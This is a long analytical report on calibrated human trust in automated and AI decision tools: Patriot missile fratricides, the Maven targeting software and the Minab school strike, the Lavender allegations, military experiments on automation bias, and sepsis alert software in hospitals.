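Many officials put more weight on equipment and coordination. In American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and finds no negligence by the crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause and listed the transponder, the broad criteria and weak rules of engagement. The Defense Science Board listed poor IFF first among three shortfalls, followed by the lack of a shared air picture and then Patriot's operating philosophy, including the operators' trust.

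*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably couldn't have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information to use in overruling the computer. On this view, the main fault was in how the Army and Raytheon developed the software, since soldiers could comment only when it was too late to change the design.

Hawley doesn't blame the crews. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, had complained of operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", but the investigators traced both to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders.

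The IFF failure is a weaker argument against the importance of trust. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado whatever the Patriot crew believed. But the Defense Science Board says that IFF had already performed poorly in many exercises, so the Army could expect some friendly aircraft not to reply. Operators were there partly to catch such cases, but their training discouraged them from looking. IFF explains less about the F/A-18 shooting if Hawley is right that the computer was tracking a missile that didn't exist. The shared air picture and the confusion over modes look more important in that case.

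There is little evidence of what the operators felt. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have trusted the symbol or may have followed a drill that told them to fire, and the public summary of the inquiry quotes none of them. Hawley infers automation bias from the training, the culture and what the crews did. He had been predicting this kind of accident since 1992, which may have made him readier to see it. The Defense Science Board and the RAF's inquiry nevertheless reached similar conclusions about training.

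### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, first responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by withdrawing the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign. Air Force approval often comes too late to intercept a ballistic missile, so the rule could have done serious harm if Iraq had launched any more. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017.

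The Army then changed the software so that a setting called Weapon Safe requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calls this a step back from full automation. The Army also tested a larger team for making firing decisions at battalion headquarters, modelled on the control rooms of the Navy's Aegis cruisers. More people and screens do not guarantee that friendly aircraft will be safe, however. The Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

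Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers how to question a classification, but courses became hardly any longer. Hawley thinks the most important change may have been the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. His team demonstrated a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, with good results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method and kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they had become expert.

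Later tests give little sign that crews became better at judging when to trust the system. When the Army tested software meant to fix the problems of 2003, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley's team had warned beforehand that the soldiers in this test were poorly trained, so its results can't separate faults in the software from lack of skill. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators met something new.

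None of these accounts gives the rates at which crews over-rely and under-rely on the system, which would settle the matter. Both rates are needed because a crew that has learned to doubt everything could let a real missile through. Combat records are a poor substitute while the Air Force makes the final decision to fire, because a crew that may not fire on its own judgment can avoid hitting friendly aircraft no matter how much it trusts the screen.

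## AI targeting and command software in use

American officers planning strikes today may use the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Its map merges more than 150 sources of data, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 had to judge a symbol on a radar screen. The first unit to receive Maven's software disconnected it because the analysts could see how often it was wrong. Tens of thousands of people now use Maven, but they may never see the errors that matter most, such as a school recorded as a military base.

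### From sensor to strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to apply AI to drone video, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. The sequence below draws mainly on *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Step | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Which data to show |
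| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | Whether the label is right |
| Nominate | Moves the detection into a target list, with a location and description | Whether to put it forward |
| Match | Ranks aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Which option to use |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command and tracks it | Whether to strike |
| Assess | Stores images and reports of the damage | Whether the strike worked |

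In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the public how a user turns an object on the screen into a detection with three clicks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. The clicks record that somebody accepted the object, but not how closely they looked at it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

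Manson, who watched the developers at work in 2023 and 2024, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that they counted six points in the decision process where a human was involved. Computers were taking over three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but by then other people had already accepted the location, description and recommended weapon the commander saw.

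Large language models have since been added to the image-recognition software. They answer questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first one used this way in Maven. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. If another model replaces Claude, users will have to learn the new model's weaknesses, even though the screen may look the same.

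### How users came to adopt Maven

Analysts soon stopped using the software in its first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017. The algorithms examined drone video one frame at a time and could find an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so the labels flickered. They also labelled everything in view, which distracted the analysts. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson says early models mistook trees for people and a cloud for a school bus.

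The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work among the analysts as free labour. This person helped them adjust the display, for example by choosing between an open box and a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on somebody's shoulder. During a live raid, the software marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had spotted. Manson says that until then, even the person sent to promote Maven had thought it would never work.

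More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at this stage, according to Kraus. The analysts could reasonably use it anyway, as long as somebody checked the detections, because a false one takes only a glance to dismiss and a missed gunman could kill someone. If six detections in ten are wrong and each takes two seconds to check, an analyst spends five seconds for every real object found.

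Ignoring the software could also be dangerous. On another occasion, American forces were about to strike when they noticed a farmer walking across the field, and they called off the attack in time. They had taken about 40 seconds to see him, while the algorithm had detected him much sooner.

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the Department of War. Later ones ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors worked in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the results shaped the next changes. Engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught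 them the system and noted what frustrated them. Some also deployed with the corps. Land Warrior's integrators had done similar work in Iraq, but only for one battalion during one deployment.

The soldiers were sceptical at first, and one told Probasco's team, "This s--- don't work." Experience overcame these doubts, she reports, and a more useful scepticism followed, in which operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. In one case soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm worse, and the developers improved it. Switching off algorithms that had got worse is the clearest sign of calibrated trust in the public record on Maven. But Probasco doesn't report how often operators did this or missed a decline, and her interviewees were mostly people who had built, run or paid for the system.

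She also gives the most widely repeated figure on Maven's benefits: with about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history. The paper doesn't define performance, and finding practice targets in an exercise is presumably easier than finding an enemy who is hiding. The comparison also concerns efficiency, which doesn't show whether the right targets were chosen.

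Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 people in the cell worked on nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If an analyst and an officer both had to review it, they would have 36 seconds each.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. By then the corps could pass on a target in under a minute, according to C4ISRNET, so a unit can evidently depend on a tool that one of its leaders considers mediocre.

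Kraus thinks the war in Ukraine was arguably Maven's breakthrough. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used it to find possible Russian targets and passed the Ukrainians as many as 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Maven then spread through all the American armed services, and NATO acquired its own version in spring 2025. In 2022 a pointed critic of Maven took over the agency that ran much of it, and within a few years he was fully convinced.

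### What the adoption figures measure

Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. A year later, Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that it had over 50,000. CSIS suggests about 80,000, but it extrapolated this number from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

None of these figures measures trust. All the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world, now use Maven, but they may have little choice. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so an analyst who distrusts it may have nowhere else to find the same data. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme with stable funding. Its uses are spreading to logistics and budgets, and an officer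 who opens it to check on supplies presumably counts as a user, as does one who selects targets.

Probasco told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing because people like it. This is plausible, since the analysts in Somalia showed that users will disconnect a tool they find useless. However, most of the commands DefenseScoop contacted wouldn't discuss how they use Maven. In August 2026, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about Maven's progress in the commands (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The Pentagon has published no trust surveys and no figures on how often users reject a correct detection or accept a wrong one, so outsiders can't calculate rates of over-reliance or under-reliance.

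### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed accusation of over-reliance on targeting software concerns Israel. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

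According to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right about 90 percent of the time. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping permission to use its lists, and they no longer had to look into why the system had chosen someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man.

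A random sample of that size is a sensible start and can estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points. But one of the officers said the number of people marked changed constantly, depending on where commanders set the threshold for counting someone as a militant. Accuracy of 90 percent at one threshold doesn't carry over to a lower one, which adds people whom the system rates as less likely to be militants. Even at 90 percent accuracy, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes. Checking a target's sex would catch only the mistakes that involved women.

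The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine every target independently. The dispute is partly that the officers describe doing something different from what the rules require. The review records could resolve that part, but they aren't public.

### The war with Iran and the Minab school

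The American and Israeli war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting times "from days into seconds", but he also wrote in the same statement that the time to coordinate targeting had fallen from weeks to hours. He may have meant different stages of the work, but he did not define them.

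A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but this rate doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because planners had drawn up lists before the war. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, whereas with Maven much of this work took several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

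On the first day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. (Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) gives a total of at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials.) Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, speaking anonymously, described a series of missed chances to the Los Angeles Times:

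1. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American intelligence still listed the site as military.
2. Builders had separated it from the base with walls and new entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.
3. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
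4. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
5. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams of these specialists, which left one instead of ten at Central Command, the headquarters that carried out the attack. Planners also hadn't involved them.

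The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's not clear why.

Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Former military officials have also blamed humans rather than AI, pointing to the outdated data that people had fed into Maven.

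Palantir and the officials could both be right. Maven may have done everything its contract required while some of its users relied on it for a check that it didn't perform. Those users could have been wrong about what it did without misjudging its accuracy. A questionnaire like TOAST would probably have missed this mistake, since it asks operators to rate their own understanding of a system, and these operators presumably thought they understood it.

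Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some. Users now have a better reason to expect Maven to check the intelligence, but they may also be more tempted to leave all the checking to it.

It is much less certain whether over-reliance was decisive. The record would have been out of date in any software, and the order for an overwhelming first attack left little time to correct it. It's also unclear whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised doubts. But the walls and the football pitch were visible in commercial satellite images, so staff who had time to check, and thought it was their job, could have found them.

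There are also fewer independent press accounts than articles. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, for example, retells via Bloomberg what appears to be the same account from the same officials. The article says that no reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

UN investigators said in September 2026 that they had reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not come out until after the 3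 November elections at the earliest.

### Why users learn little about errors

Sergeant Lee in Iraq could tell that his Land Warrior map was wrong because he knew where he was standing. People who choose targets rarely have such a simple check. Images taken after a strike may show that a building was destroyed, but not what it was for or who was inside. If an analyst rejects a real missile launcher, it may drive away without the analyst ever learning of the mistake.

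Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab. But this error was easy to recognize because the school had its own website and the strike killed more than a hundred children. If the missiles had hit an empty warehouse that the database listed as an arms depot, there might have been no investigation. Most Maven users can't read the investigators' findings on Minab, so they can't learn from them.

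Suppose that five mistaken strikes out of 13,000 become known. If those were the only mistakes, the error rate is 0.04 percent. If only one mistake in 100 becomes known, there were 500 mistakes and the rate is 3.8 percent. Users would have much the same experience in both cases, because nearly every target they accepted would seem to have been right.

Published accuracy figures don't solve this problem. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. That figure measures the accuracy of Maven's labels, which people are supposed to check, not the accuracy of the targets that remain after checking. It also has little bearing on errors like the one at Minab, where the false classification came from an old intelligence record.

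Exercises are better for learning about errors because the organisers know what the targets are. But CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published Probasco's study, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings unlike their training data, and that data on actual combat is scarce. Soldiers in North Carolina can learn how often an algorithm mistakes a cloud for a vehicle, but not how often a file on an Iranian town is ten years out of date. Users who have watched the detections improve for years have good reason to trust them, but they may also come to trust the underlying records, even if those haven't improved.

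CSET recommends that units document both AI errors and users' mistakes, as the armed services already do with accidents. It also wants operators to pass an examination before they take part in lethal operations. Maven could make documentation easier because it tags every piece of data, which lets investigators trace a decision. Someone would still have to find out what the target really was and tell the people who had accepted the target.

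### Reliability, fit and use

Even a complete record of past errors might not be enough to justify trusting some of Maven's newer functions. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, uses John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a correct answer, and mysteries, which don't, such as what an enemy will do next. He accepts reliability as a basis for trust in software that solves puzzles, but not in generative models that deal with mysteries.

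He also cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, so that 1 percent of its outputs are uncaught errors. If a better version is wrong only 2 percent of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch just one error in five, uncaught errors rise to 1.6 percent of outputs. Real users may not relax that much, but the example shows why testing the software alone isn't enough.

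*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) develops a framework for judging command systems by how well the whole system of people and machines fits its surroundings. Commanders would keep checking whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible in context, and whether feedback leads people to revise their views.

Plausibility is a weak test when the data is wrong. A building wrongly listed as the Revolutionary Guard's, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, would look like a plausible target. The third check depends on feedback, which targeting staff get late or not at all. The question of what stood on the site in Minab was a puzzle in Pfaff's sense, so the reliability of the records on which a language model bases its plans still matters a great deal.

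Plummer (2025), a former Army officer and defence official, argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that the people who use a tool should decide whether it deserves trust, and that the best measure is whether they adopt it. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before any military AI system goes into production. The assessment would cover whether the system works with poor communications, reduces mental effort, connects easily to other systems, and fails gracefully rather than catastrophically.

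The Somalia deployment supports Plummer's argument. The analysts who disconnected Maven had judged it correctly, and their refusal to use it forced the developers to improve it. Users can probably answer his first three questions after a few weeks of work, but they can answer the fourth only if they have seen the system fail and recognised the failure. Central Command staff were using Maven under the pressure of a real war, and some still mistakenly thought it was checking for stale intelligence.

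## Experiments on how officers and cadets treat AI advice

In an experiment, researchers can count how often people accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, because they decide when the advice is wrong. Outsiders can't count these errors among Maven's users. Researchers have given AI advice to American and Australian cadets and to Israeli military personnel, and have asked senior American officers what kind of AI they would trust. None of these groups deferred to AI completely, but the results differ considerably.

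If automation bias is the main problem, participants should accept wrong advice from an AI, and more readily than from a person. If algorithm aversion is the main problem, they should reject correct advice, especially when a mistake could kill someone. Military history has examples of both. The Patriot crews believed a false missile symbol. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the combat system of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

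### An aircraft test for the public and for cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person practised on five pictures of aircraft and then judged ten more:

1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, from the shape of its wings and tail.
2. In most rounds an adviser, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer. A note said either that the adviser had been through extensive testing and training or that these were still under way.
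3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew more. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. However, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions in a quiz about AI correctly, so the finding about those who knew more depends mostly on the experience people reported rather than on knowledge they had shown.

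In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who had been to university and were 25 or younger. For the main results they used only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

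| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| General trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the closest to a rate of over-reliance, and its figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, beliefs about AI, and background in AI. Cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public, although both groups had almost the same general trust in AI.

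The gap may be wider than the raw figures show, because only people who start with the right answer can switch to the wrong one. If both groups did as well in these rounds as they did in practice, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about 11 percent of the time (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and members of the public who did so gave it up about 35 percent of the time (18.2 ÷ 0.52).

Another possible explanation is that the cadets resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft. With two possible answers, a practice score of 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and somebody who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but those scores came from only five pictures, so they are a rough measure of skill.

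### What the cadets' training may explain

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training made the difference but accept that they can't prove it. All West Point cadets learn the basics of working with AI and take courses on warfighting and decision-making. They scored nearly twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, but in the statistical model, a stronger background in AI didn't predict fewer mistakes. If training helped, it probably worked through something other than knowledge of AI, such as the habit of checking before deciding.

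The cadets' response to the notes about testing is better evidence for the training. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. Cadets also treated AI and human advisers almost alike, so they seem to have been cautious about advice in general. The researchers varied the notes independently of accuracy, so the notes were no guide to it, but the cadets could not have known that.

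Other differences between the groups could matter too. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets all came from one American academy, while the public sample covered nine countries. Even if training explains the difference, few soldiers get as much of it as the cadets did. In *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today.

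The results on algorithm aversion are much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds with AI advice and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias. The design implies that the AI was right in about half of these rounds, or 258 of the cadets' 516. If all 229 cases of "aversion" were real, cadets would have rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. The count almost certainly includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change, so it can't be used as a rate of under-reliance.

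An adviser that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no more accurate than a coin flip, so anyone with some skill at the task would do best to ignore it. A participant who never changed an answer would have shown no automation bias. The experiment is good evidence that cadets can resist bad advice, but it doesn't show whether they would use a good tool.

### Strikes that could kill civilians

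*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system for the experiments. Some participants received intelligence from the AI system and others from human intelligence officers.

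*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from humans, especially if many civilians could die. The gap disappeared when participants got more detailed information. A reader's comment under Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this information as three pieces of source data for each strike. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

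The finding seriously challenges the common assumption that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine proposes. But it only shows a difference between responses to AI and human proposals, and both groups could still have approved too much. If one group approved 95 percent of the strikes that human officers proposed, and another approved 85 percent of the same strikes when an AI proposed them, researchers would find algorithm aversion even though both groups approved the large majority.

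The participants' caution also may not have been a mistake. An officer may reasonably assume that a human analyst has looked at the evidence behind a recommendation, but not that software has. Showing the evidence removes that reason for preferring the human, which would explain why the gap closed.

According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. But in the drone-security study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw explanations were more likely to abandon a right answer when the tool contradicted them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, asked 263 civilians without medical training to sort casualties in a simulation and then judge an AI's choices. Explanations had the greatest effect on trust when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. An explanation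 that only makes people surer of what they already think won't help them notice a mistake they share with the AI. If officers approve more strikes after seeing an explanation, that is an improvement only if they should approve those additional strikes.

### Shoot or hold fire

Cadets in Australia seem to have ignored AI advice almost entirely in a 2024 experiment. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 trainee officers control of a simulated remote gun. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and could click a mouse to shoot. They were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

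Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets chose correctly. The model's estimates imply that in the sharper footage of one scene, cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger carried a camera, usually shooting someone who posed no threat. Correct labels could therefore have improved their accuracy substantially in the camera case.

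The cadets may have dismissed the labels altogether because the researchers had told them that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves. With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. For the sharper clips of the other scene, the estimated effect of a correct label was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with anything from slight harm to a large benefit.

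### What senior officers say they would trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in nine versions of a military AI in an imagined war against a major power. He used a conjoint experiment, in which the features of each case vary at random so that the researcher can separate their effects. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

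Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with trust falling by 0.31 between the lowest and highest number of deaths. Increasing precision from moderate to maximum raised trust by only 0.11. Average trust was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted AI more under international regulation than under none. Whether an adversary had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, although people often argue for military AI out of fear of falling behind.

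Lushenko calls the officers sceptical, but only one of the averages he discusses, for the highest number of civilian deaths (0.47), is below the midpoint of the scale. In an earlier account, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), he describes a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers that doesn't represent the US military.

He then ran the survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. This seems to conflict with the West Point cadets' caution, but people's ratings of an imagined system may be a poor guide to how they will respond to a wrong answer. The West Point cadets had trust scores close to the public's but made far fewer mistakes.

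### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | What they did | Could they check the AI? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets and 702 civilians | Identified aircraft before and after advice | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approved or rejected simulated strikes | Better when they had more information | Less approval for AI than for humans |
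| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Shot or held fire in a simulation | Yes, by watching the video | No detectable effect of AI labels |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | Rated imagined systems | There was no advice to check | Less trust with autonomy and civilian deaths |

The stakes probably explain part of the difference. The best evidence is from the Israeli study, where the gap between AI and human intelligence widened when more civilians were at risk. Comparisons between studies are less informative because the participants and tasks also differed. All the deaths were hypothetical, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would on a night shift.

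Whether participants could see the AI's errors may matter even more. The West Point cadets could look at the wing again, and the Australians could watch the stranger's hands. A Patriot crew had only a symbol to go on, and a Maven user may have only an old database entry. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds, in which a hidden feature prevented checking, because following the AI there couldn't fairly be called a mistake. Those rounds most resembled a Patriot crew's work. The low rate of automation bias at West Point therefore can't be generalized to tools whose errors users can't see.

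The participants also acted alone. In a unit, an officer may have orders to use the tool, a commander waiting for targets and colleagues who accept everything it proposes. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than they should, the result could be just as bad even if the individual is unbiased. The Israeli officers' disputed account of hasty approvals with Lavender could therefore be true even if the same officers would prefer a human analyst's advice in an experiment.

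### What a single session leaves out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. If a tool is wrong once in 50 recommendations, a person who sees ten has only an 18 percent chance of seeing an error. In short experiments, researchers therefore have to make their tools fail far more often than any army would accept. Frequent errors may keep participants alert, so these experiments could understate how much operators will defer to a good tool after months without a visible mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

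They could also overstate it. Lushenko cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as users met errors and poor performance, and he acknowledges that his own survey can't show change over time or the effects of anxiety and lack of sleep. To find out which way trust moves, researchers would have to have the same officers use the same tool for months, plant occasional errors in cases where the correct answer is known, and record each officer's judgment before and after the advice.

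## Sepsis alerts, AI advice in clinics and colonoscopy

Hospital software logs its warnings and what clinicians did about them, often for years. Researchers can therefore see how reliance changes in real work, which they can't do from a 12-minute experiment or the public record on Maven. In some cases they can also check the patient's file to judge whether a warning was right.

Logs show that staff at one American health system acknowledged 13 percent of the alerts from a widely used sepsis tool, while clinicians at five Johns Hopkins hospitals answered 89 percent of the alerts from another. In Nairobi, clinicians at first took little notice of serious warnings from an AI tool, but acted on many more of them after their employer fixed the software and coached them. Heavy use may also make doctors worse at working without AI. After clinics in Poland introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced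 doctors found fewer growths when working without it than they had before.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and alert fatigue

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and every hour of delay in treatment raises the risk of death. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

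A University of Michigan team then tested the model independently on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model's area under the curve was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. This number is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

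Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) report that the model caught only a third of sepsis cases and that only about one alert in 46 came within 24 hours of onset. Their paper, *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, is a study of a rival system.

Epic and its critics were partly measuring different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the evaluators says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

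Timing was also a problem. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that an accuracy figure for the model fell from 87 to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect doctors' own suspicion, and its inputs included antibiotics. Doctors can easily agree with a warning that arrives after they have begun treatment, but it adds nothing, so a log could show frequent agreement even if the tool is useless.

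Alert fatigue sets in when staff get so many needless alerts that they stop paying attention to any of them. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) offers two possible reasons. The model may have become less accurate with an unfamiliar disease, or there may have been more very sick patients than the nurses could attend to, in which case even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward.

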